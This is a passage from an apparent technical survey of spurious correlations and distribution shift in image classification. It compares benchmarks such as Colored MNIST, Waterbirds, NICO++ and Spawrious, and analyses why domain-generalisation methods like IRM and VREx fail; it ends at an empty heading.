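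The estimation method avoids this jump by treating very low densities as zero. In one check, Ye and colleagues added blue to the digits, with an intensity close to 0 in training and close to 1 at test. They drew the intensities from truncated normal distributions, which can in principle produce any value in between, so under a strict reading of the definition there is no diversity shift. The method estimated a shift of 0.93, which is surely more sensible. But because it uses two cut-offs, a value whose density in one dataset lies between 10⁻¹² and 5 × 10⁻⁴ counts towards neither shift.

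With continuous measurements, nearly every test value is absent from the training data. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a different criterion for "unseen", using an outcome that rises and falls in waves across two features. Small scattered holes in the training data leave the test data in-distribution, while one connected hole about as wide as a wave creates a diversity shift. This criterion depends on what a model could plausibly fill in, which seems more relevant than a density cut-off, but applying it requires knowing how quickly the outcome varies.

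### A new hospital

Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia networks on X-rays from Indiana, a hospital system absent from the training data. If the feature is "which hospital", every test value is new, so the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. Both values are the same for the network trained with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals and the one trained with very unequal rates, but the second did worse in Indiana because of the correlation between hospital and pneumonia in its training data. A test on a new domain can therefore reveal reliance on a spurious feature even when the correlation shift is 0.

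Whether a change counts as correlation shift or diversity shift also depends on how the feature is described. Signs that an X-ray was taken at the bedside could appear in any hospital, and if they go with pneumonia more often in one than in another, that part of the change is a correlation shift. The type of shift also depends on how the data are split. Wiles and colleagues used the tissue images of Camelyon17 to create a spurious correlation between hospital and tumour, while Ye and colleagues held out one hospital from the same collection and classed it as diversity shift.

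### Both shifts at once

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, built datasets that combine the shifts of Wiles and colleagues. In one example, every square in the training images is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, while the background is orange or green. The test images contain all combinations, including ones with a purple background that never appears in training. Across 168 pairs of training and test sets, combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. But when one shift was much harder than the others, it tended to determine the difficulty of the combination by itself.

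The formulas of Ye and colleagues can understate the correlation shift in such mixtures. The correlation between shape and colour alone gives a correlation shift of 0.67. Including the purple background makes each feature value a pair of colours, one for the shape and one for the background, which gives a correlation shift of 0.54 and a diversity shift of 0.17. If every test image had a purple background, no pair would occur in both datasets, so the formulas would give a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0, even though colour had stopped predicting shape. The two values cannot add up to more than 1, so when the diversity shift is close to 1, as in PACS, an estimated correlation shift of zero is weak evidence that the correlations are unchanged.

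### Small shifts in skin-cancer images

Most benchmarks use extreme correlations. In *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) tested weak ones by pasting a coloured square near the border of every training image. The share of each class with the colour associated with it ranged from 52% to 80%, giving conflict ratios of 48% to 20%. If the test colours were random, the correlation shifts would be 0.02 to 0.30.

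They did this for nine two-class tasks made from ImageNet and for melanoma detection. To add a diversity shift, they tested the ImageNet networks on subclasses missing from training, for example on sunflowers and tulips after training on orchids, poppies and roses. This stretches the definition of Ye and colleagues, which assumes that the core features occur in both datasets. For melanoma, they used images from other hospitals and images taken with ordinary cameras instead of a dermatoscope, the magnifying device dermatologists use.

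As the training correlation grew, performance rose steadily on test images with the same colour scheme and fell steadily on images with a different one. No threshold appeared below which the network ignored the squares. The steady trend implies that a 52% correlation has only a small effect, and the Gaussian model of Pan and colleagues predicts the same pattern. In that model, when the features are equally clean, the best rule gives the spurious one a relative weight of about 0.01 at a conflict ratio of 48% and 0.24 at 20%. But many weak correlations could add up, and nobody can annotate them all.

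The researchers compared this with earlier results on real artefacts in skin images, such as rulers, ink marks and dark corners. Sorting the images so that these artefacts predicted the diagnosis in training but were misleading at test gave a similar decline. Those earlier results are harder to interpret because changing the strength of the correlation also changed which images were in each set.

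Giving the squares a colour never seen in training, or removing them, did almost no harm. By Ye's definition, a new colour is a diversity shift in the spurious feature and rearranging the old colours is a correlation shift, so here the diversity shift did less harm. New subclasses also slightly weakened the influence of the squares. On ImageNet, the slope of performance against training bias fell from 1.17 to 0.98 with the same colour scheme and from 1.22 to 1.10 with a different one. Bissoto and colleagues had expected the opposite, that networks would rely more on the squares when the objects were unfamiliar, but they give no margin of error for these differences. The result is also compatible with that of Jeon and colleagues, since a network can depend less on a shortcut and still make more mistakes overall.

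Bissoto and colleagues conclude that biased networks learn the core features fully, because the networks performed well without the squares. Even with their strongest correlation, each ImageNet training set of 2,400 images contained 480 conflicting ones. Waterbirds has half as many in a training set twice as large.

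## Which benchmarks test this problem, and which test unseen domains?

In the first seven datasets in the table, a spurious feature points to the wrong label in few or no training examples. In the next five, from PACS to Camelyon17, the test images come from a domain absent from training. The last four are harder to classify. Group sizes for Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and NICO++ come from Yang and colleagues, and the Spawrious entry comes from *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023).

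| Benchmark | Task | Spurious feature or domains | Conflict ratio or smallest group | Test data | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (debiasing version) | Name the digit | Colour | 0.5–5% | Colour unrelated to digit | Average accuracy |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Name the object | Type of image corruption | 0.5–5% | Corruption unrelated to object | Average accuracy |
| BFFHQ | Young or old | Gender | 0.5% | Only young men and old women | Average accuracy |
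| BAR | Name the action | Place | None at first, 1% or 5% in later versions | Only actions in unusual places | Average accuracy |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 5%; 56 waterbirds on land | Each label half on each background | Worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) | About as skewed as training | Worst-group accuracy |
| UrbanCars | City car or country car | Background and a second object | 5% for each; 0.25% for both at once | All combinations equally common | Loss of accuracy when a shortcut misleads |
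| PACS | 7 kinds of animal and object | Photo, art, cartoon, sketch | No image in the test style | The held-out style | Average accuracy |
| OfficeHome | 65 everyday objects | Art, clip art, product photo, ordinary photo | No image in the test style | The held-out style | Average accuracy |
| Terra Incognita | 10 classes of wild-animal photo | 4 camera locations | No image from the test location | The held-out location | Average accuracy |
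| DomainNet | 345 kinds of object | 6 styles | No image in the test style | The held-out style | Average accuracy |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or not | 5 hospitals | No image from the test hospital | One fixed hospital | Average accuracy |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | 6 settings, such as grass or water | 0 images | Unseen settings, or all groups | Average or worst-group accuracy |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 196 images (8.6%) | Both animals in both settings | Worst-group accuracy |
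| Spawrious | 4 dog breeds | 6 backgrounds | No dog on another breed's background | Almost always another breed's background | Average accuracy |
| WILDS | 10 separate tasks | Hospitals, cameras, regions and others | Varies | Unseen domains, rare groups or both | Varies |

The idea of a conflict ratio fits CelebA badly because the dataset's spurious cue works in only one direction, whereas both backgrounds in Waterbirds mislead. About 2% of the men in CelebA's training set are blond, so "man" strongly predicts "not blond". But only about a quarter of the women are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for women too.

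A test set made up entirely of bias-conflicting examples, as in BFFHQ and BAR, cannot distinguish a network that ignores the spurious attribute from one that has overcorrected. On BFFHQ, a rule that called every man young and every woman old would score 100% using gender alone. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of age and gender, the same rule would score 50%, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

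### Measured positions

Ye and colleagues used the four-step method from the last section to estimate the diversity shift and correlation shift of many datasets. For comparison, the right-hand columns of the next table show the values their formulas give when the training environments are pooled and the nuisance feature is taken to be the style, location, hospital, colour, gender or setting.

| Dataset | Diversity shift, estimated | Correlation shift, estimated | Diversity shift, by formula | Correlation shift, by formula |
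|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Colored MNIST (two classes) | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.75 |
| CelebA (modified) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| NICO (modified) | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.86 |

The estimates separate the datasets into the two expected families but do not rank them reliably within each family. NICO, the predecessor of NICO++, has the largest correlation shift of the three by the formula but the smallest by the estimate. In Ye and colleagues' version, 96% of the training animals are in a forest or on grass, and 90% of the test animals are on snow or a beach. The estimation network has to recognise these settings in about 4,000 photographs, which is much harder than telling red from green. The estimate for Camelyon17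 has an error of ±0.80, which makes it too imprecise to be useful.

ImageNet-V2 was built by imitating the procedure behind the original ImageNet, yet its estimated correlation shift is 0.49, more than CelebA's. With only ten images per class, its estimated density could differ from the original's by chance alone.

Ye and colleagues did not measure Waterbirds. If the two labels are weighted equally, the formula gives Waterbirds a value of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, about the same as for their CelebA data.

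Ye and colleagues modified CelebA by dropping most of the women without blond hair, so gender predicts the label in both directions, with conflict ratios of 3.8% and 7.6% in the two training environments. Their test set has 362 faces in each of the four groups, and they report average accuracy, which was 87.2% for ERM. Comparing that figure with the worst-group accuracies of 40% to 73% on the usual CelebA would make standard training look far better than it is.

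OfficeHome's low diversity estimate may reflect real similarity between its domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how unfamiliar each domain looks to a model trained on another, and found that the domains within standard benchmarks are not well separated. A catalogue photograph of a chair, for example, looks fairly similar to an ordinary photograph of one. The near-zero correlation estimates are also plausible because, as *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) points out, classes are spread more evenly across domains in the Office and VLCS collections than across backgrounds in spurious-correlation benchmarks.

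### Two datasets called Colored MNIST

The name "Colored MNIST" refers to at least two datasets, which need different solutions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced one with two classes, low digits and high digits, in which a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour agrees with the given label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% at test time. The version that Nam, Lee and their colleagues used for debiasing has ten classes, correct labels and one pooled training set.

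| | Version of Arjovsky and colleagues | Debiasing version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Two environments | One set |
| Wrong labels | 25% | None |
| Training examples with a misleading colour | 10% and 20% | 0.5–5% |
| Test examples with a misleading colour | 90% | About 90% |
| Score by guessing | 50% | 10% |
| Score by shape alone | At most 75% | About 96% |

In the two-environment version, colour gives the right label for 85% of the pooled training data, and shape for 75%. When the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule on these data always follows colour, no matter how many examples there are. The evidence against colour is that its agreement with the label falls from 90% in one environment to 80% in the other, while shape's agreement stays at 75%.

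In the debiasing version, shape always predicts the label correctly, so a network with enough data should learn to use it. The examples are not labelled by environment, and the evidence against relying on colour comes from the few examples where colour doesn't match the label.

A method that compares environments therefore has nothing to compare in the debiasing version. In the two-environment version, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a method that gives more weight to difficult examples may give more weight to mislabeled ones. Success on one dataset is weak evidence that a method will work on the other.

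The scores are also easy to confuse. On the two-environment version, Ye and colleagues report 29.9% for ERM, which is far below chance, and 60.2% for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every environment. Lee and colleagues report a similar ERM score, 35.2%, on the debiasing version at a conflict ratio of 0.5%, but on that dataset it is far above chance. IRM cannot run on the debiasing version unless someone first divides it into environments, so the 60.2% does not show that IRM would raise the 35.2% to a similar level.

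Sometimes it is unclear which version of a benchmark was used. Bell and colleagues report a best worst-group accuracy of 71.1% on "CMNIST" but leave it out of their dataset descriptions. That accuracy is close to the most a method can achieve if a quarter of the labels are wrong, but mediocre if the labels are right.

### Which domain is held out

With PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, researchers usually use *leave-one-domain-out* evaluation, in which they train on all domains but one, test on the remaining one, repeat this for every domain and average the results. *NICO++* describes this as a compromise, which researchers accept because the usual collections have only four to six domains. Ye and colleagues kept a fixed split for their other datasets because rotating the domains would destroy the shift they were built to contain.

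DomainBed, a widely used software suite for domain generalisation, includes Arjovsky and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST as three environments, in which colour agrees with the label for 90%, 80% and 10% of images.

- If the 10% environment is the test set, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training data. A network that follows it scores 10%.
- If the 80% environment is the test set, the average agreement in training is 50%. Colour is useless, and the best rule uses shape and scores 75%.
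- If the 90% environment is the test set, the average agreement in training is 45%. Shape is still the better guide, and the best rule again scores 75%.

Only the first split tests for reliance on colour. A network that fails it completely, with 10% accuracy, still averages (10 + 75 + 75)/3 = 53% over the three splits, compared with 75% for one that always uses shape. *FML-bench* (2026) still uses DomainBed's Colored MNIST to test AI research agents. Their task is to improve on ERM, with priority given to average accuracy on unseen test domains.

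Averages over PACS hide a similar difference. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM scored 95.9% when photographs were the unseen domain and 77.1% when sketches were. But the networks in such comparisons have usually been pretrained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so photographs are hardly unseen. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that this pretraining leaks information about the test data, most clearly when the test domain resembles ImageNet. Training from random weights would prevent the leak, but PACS and VLCS are too small for that.

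### One shortcut or two

Photographs usually contain more than one feature that could mislead a classifier. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Zhiheng Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to test this case. Each image combines a car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and the task is to classify the car as a city car or a country car. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images. Both match in 90.25% of the images, exactly one does in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%.

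Suppose someone knows that the background is a shortcut but not that the object is one, and balances the training data so that each kind of car appears equally often on each background. The background no longer helps predict the label, but the object still agrees with the label 95% of the time, so a network can rely on the object more than before. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that when existing methods reduced reliance on one shortcut, they increased reliance on another.

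Worst-group accuracy, the usual metric, can miss the change. If the validation data have the same correlation with the object, a rule that uses only the object would have a worst-group accuracy of 95%, because it is equally accurate in all four groups formed by car and background. On the balanced test set, its worst-group accuracy would fall to 50%. The metric only measures reliance on annotated features, so Waterbirds, where only the background is annotated, cannot be used to detect this problem.

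### One-to-one and many-to-many correlations

Lynch and colleagues generated the images in Spawrious with Stable Diffusion and used a captioning model to remove those without a visible dog. The task is to tell four dog breeds apart. In the *one-to-one* version, each breed has its own background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of every breed share one neutral background, such as a beach. In the test set, every breed appears on a background it never had in training. Another breed had that background in training, except for the corgis in the medium version, which appear in snow, a background absent from that version's training images.

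These exceptions are weaker evidence than those in Waterbirds. An image of a bulldog on a beach shows that bulldogs can appear outside their usual jungle, but the beach is not associated with another breed. The training set therefore has no bias-conflicting examples by the definition used here, although 3% and 13% of its images break the pattern.

In the *many-to-many* version, two breeds share two backgrounds. Bulldogs and dachshunds might appear only on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis only in deserts and on mountains. The test set swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs of breeds. The training set has no exceptions to this pattern, but the background identifies only the pair, so a network must still learn to tell a bulldog from a dachshund. A network that used the background to choose the pair and the dog's appearance to choose within it would fit the training set perfectly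 but misclassify every test image.

ERM did neither as well nor as badly as it might have. The table shows its accuracy with a pretrained ResNet-50.

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

Every method that Lynch and colleagues tried scored 98% to 99% on new images with the training backgrounds. The errors on the test set also suggest that the methods relied on the background. In the hard one-to-one version, the most common mistake was to label a dachshund as a labrador, and the test dachshunds stood in snow, where most of the training labradors had been.

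Lynch and colleagues conclude that many-to-many correlations are usually harder. The table only partly supports this, since the easy many-to-many version was the easiest of the six for this network. The difficulty levels differ only in which breeds are paired with which backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues chose the pairings by how well ERM did, and offer no theory of why some are harder. The pairing seems to matter at least as much as the structure of the correlation.

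### Do the benchmarks agree?

If these datasets measured the same ability, they should favour the same methods. Bell and colleagues checked this with the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for about twenty methods. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, DFR, was the second-worst on NICO++. (DFR retrains only the last layer of a network, using data with balanced groups.)

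To find out why, Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

- *ERM failure*: standard training should be much less accurate on some groups than on others.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

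The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. The mutual information between label and spurious feature will not do, because it ignores how easily a network can use the feature. If random noise replaced every background in Waterbirds, there would be nothing left to exploit, but each image would still have its "water" or "land" annotation, so the mutual information would stay the same. Bell and colleagues instead train two copies of a model, one with ERM and one with a reweighted loss. They then compare the probabilities that the two assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

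K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ERM model)].

A high K means that penalising the shortcut helps a lot, so the shortcut was a large part of the difficulty. If the reported values are averages per image, as they presumably are, the K of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that reweighting multiplied the probability of the correct label by about e^1.32 = 3.7.

K changed as expected when Bell and colleagues altered the datasets. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or blurred the bird with noise, and fell when they blurred the background. They also made two datasets as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and it had the same K as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants has photographs from Asia and Europe. The continent is too hard to recognise to serve as a shortcut, and K was low.

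| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups | Requirements failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | None |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | None |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | None |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | None |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | None |
| CMNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | None |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | Convergent validity |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | None |
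| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | All three |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | Convergent validity |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | None |

The spread is a standard deviation in percentage points. The values of K for CivilComments and MultiNLI come from a language model, so they are not comparable with the others.

ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs for studying backgrounds, failed partly because it has no background annotations in the collection of Yang and colleagues, so Bell and colleagues had to use its nine classes as groups. The results for Waterbirds are also less independent than they look, because Citybirds has the same birds, group sizes and K. The two datasets were therefore almost bound to agree, and each raised the other's convergent validity.

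The negative K of NICO++ may explain why its results differ from those on Waterbirds. Giving small groups more weight worsened predictions for its worst group, which suggests that shortcuts are not its main difficulty. Two other measurements support this. Yang and colleagues list NICO++ under attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalisation, but not under spurious correlations. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NICO++*, compared nine datasets and found that theirs had the largest change in the images' appearance and the smallest change in how images relate to labels. They present this as an advantage, which it is for testing unseen domains.

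NICO++ scores are also noisy. Its 17,483 test images are divided among 360 groups (60 × 6), or about 49 per group. In the experiments of Bell and colleagues, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on the worst group, which correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct out of 45. A score near 38% on 45 images has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the 5.8-point standard deviation of the published scores across methods. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise than this suggests because all methods are tested on the same images, but a rank of second-worst could still be due in large part to chance. When Bell and colleagues trained the methods themselves, a different one (LISA, which blends pairs of training images) came first on Waterbirds.

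Bell and colleagues suggest computing a new dataset's K and using whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In a test on eight datasets, this recipe gave the best result, or tied for it, on five. It beat the method with the best average over all benchmarks by about 0.35 points on average, but did 3.6 points worse on MetaShift. It also requires group labels. The safer finding is that four methods that rebalance the data or the loss did well on most of the benchmarks.

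Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA because its annotators assigned every face one of two genders and the task ties gender to hair colour. They think nobody should use it as a benchmark.

### Benchmarks on which the shortcut pays

Standard training often gets the best scores on domain generalisation benchmarks, which is surprising if spurious features do as much harm as the earlier sections suggest. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that in many of these benchmarks, the change between training and test data does not make spurious features harmful, so using them does not hurt a model's test performance.

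*Accuracy on the line* is a warning sign that a benchmark may not test whether models rely on shortcuts. When many models are plotted by their accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data, the points often lie along a rising line, so the best model on one is also the best on the other. If relying on a shortcut raises familiar accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy, the line should disappear. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition for this, which is that the spurious correlation must be reversed or sufficiently weakened in the shifted data.

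The Gaussian model of Pan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the spurious correlation must weaken in a test set before the test favours a model that ignores the shortcut. At a conflict ratio of 5%, the best rule for the training data, which used the background, scored 97.3% on aligned and 70.9% on conflicting examples. A rule that used only the core feature scored 92.1% on both. The two rules do equally well when about 20% of the test examples conflict, and below that the rule that uses the background is more accurate. A test set with a conflict ratio of 15%, three times that of the training set, would therefore still favour the model that relies on the shortcut. At 50%, as in Waterbirds, the core-only rule scores 92.1% and the other rule 84.1%.

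Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them, including many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The researchers recommend using benchmarks without this pattern and advise against averaging over datasets with and without it. For future benchmarks, they suggest looking for events that naturally change a correlation, such as a pandemic.

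The pattern is an imperfect sign, though, because models differ in overall quality as well as in their reliance on shortcuts, and a better model may do better everywhere. Waterbirds certainly contains a harmful shortcut, yet of the two Waterbirds networks of Sagawa and colleagues, the one with higher average accuracy also had much higher worst-group accuracy, although two networks are a small sample.

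Whether a dataset shows accuracy on the line depends on label quality and training time as well as on the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on versions of Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise and tested them with correct labels and a weaker colour correlation. With little noise, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also had higher accuracy on the test data, but with more noise they had lower test accuracy. On satellite images with noisy labels, the two accuracies rose together again when training stopped before the model had fitted every label.

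A follow-up study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), suggests that averages conceal harmful correlations even in datasets where models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on unseen domains. The researchers searched the test sets of common benchmarks for subsets where this relation reverses, and found some that made up more than half of the test set. A search like this will find some reversals by chance, so it matters that the images in each subset also had something recognisable in common. If the result holds, some benchmarks that look useless for studying shortcuts contain a usable test.

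### Which benchmarks still have room for improvement

Most of these datasets are still in use. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances* reports results on PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes DomainBed, WILDS and NICO++ as the foundations of its benchmark. In 2026, Pan and colleagues used versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, which are among the datasets with few bias-conflicting examples.

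Methods that are allowed to use group labels have little room left to improve on Waterbirds. Lynch and colleagues cite a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% for group DRO and made Spawrious partly for that reason. If some of the birds have wrong labels, as the list of misfiled species suggests, the last few points of accuracy may not measure anything useful. On Spawrious, the best of the six methods that Lynch and colleagues tested reached 68.9% in the hard many-to-many version. Corrupted CIFAR-10 also leaves plenty of room for improvement, since even at a conflict ratio of 5%, ERM reaches only about half the accuracy of training on unbiased data.

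Among the unseen-domain datasets, Camelyon17 barely separated the methods that Ye and colleagues compared, with 15 of the 16 scoring between 93.5% and 95.5%. On PACS, the best average score in the 2026 comparison was 87.3%. Scores reached 98.9% on photographs, but no method exceeded 81.0% on sketches. Terra Incognita was much harder, and the best method in Ye and colleagues' comparison scored 43.6%.

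These figures come from networks of moderate size. CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images, does well on the standard unseen-domain benchmarks without further training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* takes this as a sign that these benchmarks are too easy for large models, and adds that CLIP's training data may have included some of the test images.

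## Why do domain generalisation methods often fail on this problem?

Domain generalisation methods compare training domains. They penalise a network if its features, predictions or losses change between domains, because whatever causes the change may be unreliable in new domains. A biased dataset such as Waterbirds usually comes as a single pool of images, so these methods have no separate domains to compare. Dividing the pool helps only if the spurious correlation differs between the parts, and some methods fail even then.

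The methods split a network into φ, which turns an image x into a list of features φ(x), and a classifier w, which turns the features into a label. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. When the environments are of equal size, ERM minimises Σ R_e. Each method adds a penalty to this sum, weighted by a hyperparameter λ.

### Matching the features

*Domain-adversarial neural networks* (DANN) contain a second classifier, d, which tries to tell from φ(x) which domain an image came from. Training adjusts φ so that d fails:

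min over φ, w; max over d: Σ R_e(w∘φ) − λ·L(d∘φ),

where L is the loss of the domain guess. CORAL, or correlation alignment, has no second classifier. It computes the covariance matrix C of the features in each domain and adds λ‖C₁ − C₂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole distributions through a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are:

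MMD² = E k(z, z′) + E k(u, u′) − 2·E k(z, u).

Here z and z′ are the features of random images from one domain, and u and u′ those of random images from the other.

None of these penalties uses the label. On PACS, they discourage a network from encoding drawing style, which reveals the domain. But in the two-class Colored MNIST, half of the digits in each environment are red, so colour alone does not reveal which environment an image came from. The penalties are therefore zero for a network that uses only colour.

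Feature matching penalises a network that uses both colour and shape, because the covariance between the two features differs across environments. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images in both environments, while colour agrees in 90% of one and 80% of the other. With each feature coded as +1 or −1, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in the second. Dropping either feature removes the difference, but dropping shape increases the training loss less because colour predicts the training labels better. Feature matching can therefore push a network towards the shortcut.

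If the two backgrounds of Waterbirds are used as the domains, matching the feature distributions across them removes the background from the features, but it also limits accuracy. Waterbirds make up 85.2% of the training images on water and 1.6% of those on land. If the features have the same distribution on both backgrounds, so do the predictions, and the network must predict "waterbird" equally often on each. It therefore misclassifies at least 21.6% of the training images, compared with 23.2% if it always predicted "landbird". Matching the features separately within each label avoids this conflict, but someone must record the background of every image.

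### Matching the predictions

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does take the label into account. It looks for features on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment:

min over φ, w: Σ R_e(w∘φ), where w also minimises R_e(w∘φ) for each e separately.

This is hard to solve, because each environment adds an optimisation problem of its own. The usual practical version, IRMv1, instead asks whether scaling the network's output f by a factor s would lower the loss in any environment:

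Σ [ R_e(f) + λ·(dR_e(s·f)/ds at s = 1)² ].

*Risk extrapolation* (VREx) has a simpler penalty, the variance of the losses across environments:

Σ R_e(f) + λ·Var(R₁, …, R_m).

Take the two Colored MNIST environments again, with conflict ratios of 10% and 20%, and a rule that uses only colour. Its output is +c for one colour and −c for the other. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled data, so the best c is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. In the first environment a more confident rule would do better (c = ln 9 = 2.20), and in the second a less confident one (c = ln 4 = 1.39). The derivatives in the IRM penalty are −0.087 and +0.087, and their square is 0.0075. The losses are 0.336 and 0.509, which differ from their mean by 0.087 in each direction, so the VREx variance is also 0.0075. For a rule like this one, fitted to two pooled environments of equal size with conflict ratios β₁ and β₂, the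 two penalties are always the same:

c²(β₁ − β₂)² / 4.

A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both environments and has no penalty, but its average loss is 0.562, compared with 0.423 for one that uses only colour. The IRM objective therefore favours colour until the penalty weight λ reaches about 20.

Now suppose both environments have a conflict ratio of 5%. The best c is ln 19 = 2.94 in each, the losses are equal, and both penalties are zero, so colour is invariant by either method's standard. If shape always gives the right label, it is invariant too, and the choice between them depends on ordinary training, which favours easy features, as described earlier. If shape is sometimes wrong and colour predicts the label better, IRM's objective itself favours colour.

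The success of these methods therefore depends on how much the conflict ratio varies between environments. Ye and colleagues' versions of CelebA and NICO each have two training environments, and the second has twice as many conflicting examples as the first. The table shows the result of applying the formula to a rule that uses only the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Conflict ratios | Penalty on the spurious rule |
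|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (two classes) | 10.0% and 20.0% | 0.0075 |
| CelebA (modified) | 3.8% and 7.6% | 0.0029 |
| NICO (modified) | 2.4% and 4.9% | 0.0016 |
| Two equally biased environments | 5.0% and 5.0% | 0 |

At the low conflict ratios typical of debiasing benchmarks, doubling the ratio raises it by only a few percentage points, so the signal is weak. A larger difference between the ratios would strengthen it. For example, ratios of 1% and 9% still give a pooled ratio of 5%, but the penalty is 0.0139, almost twice that of Colored MNIST.

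### Too few environments, or the wrong version of the penalty

Two shortcuts that are unstable separately can form a stable rule together. Suppose that colour conflicts with the label in 10% of one environment and 20% of the other, while the background conflicts in 20% of the first and 10% of the second. If the two are independent given the label, then in each environment both point to the correct label in 72% of images, exactly one does in 26% and neither does in 2%. A rule that counts how many of the two point to each label is therefore invariant, and it is right 85% of the time if it guesses when they disagree. If shape is right only 75% of the time, IRM will select this rule over shape. A third environment in which colour and background each conflict 20% of the time would show that the rule is not invariant.

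*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, in a linear model, IRM needs more training environments than the spurious features have dimensions. With fewer, it can learn a rule based on those features. Photographs have many possible shortcuts, and collections with more than half a dozen domains are uncommon. In the nonlinear case, as Ye and colleagues summarise the result, IRM does not improve on ERM unless the test data are sufficiently similar to the training data, which is a serious limitation because IRM is meant to handle data that differ.

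Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a different weakness in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* The practical penalty checks only whether rescaling the output would help, and a rule can pass this check without being invariant. A small calculation with squared loss shows how. Let the output be a·shape + b·colour, let p be the correlation of shape with the label and q_e that of colour in environment e. The penalty is zero when

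a² + b² + 2abp·q_e = a·p + b·q_e.

If a = 1/(2p), the two terms with q_e cancel, leaving a² + b² = 1/2. When shape is right 90% of the time, p = 0.8, which gives a = 0.625 and b = 0.331. This rule satisfies the constraint in every environment, whatever the value of q_e, so adding environments cannot rule it out. With conflict ratios of 10% and 20%, its average loss is 0.27, compared with 0.36 for shape alone, so training with IRMv1 leads to this rule. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data would give almost the same rule, with a = 0.594 and b = 0.367.

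In this example, shape has more weight than colour, so shape still decides every predicted label and colour harms only the confidence. When colour is mostly reversed (90% conflicting), the rule's loss rises to 0.76, while the loss of shape alone stays at 0.36. Rules of this kind also exist only when shape is right more than 85.4% of the time, so the problem does not arise in Colored MNIST, where shape is right 75% of the time. When shape is always right, such a rule exists but has a higher loss than shape alone, and IRMv1 does not choose it.

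### When the training error reaches zero

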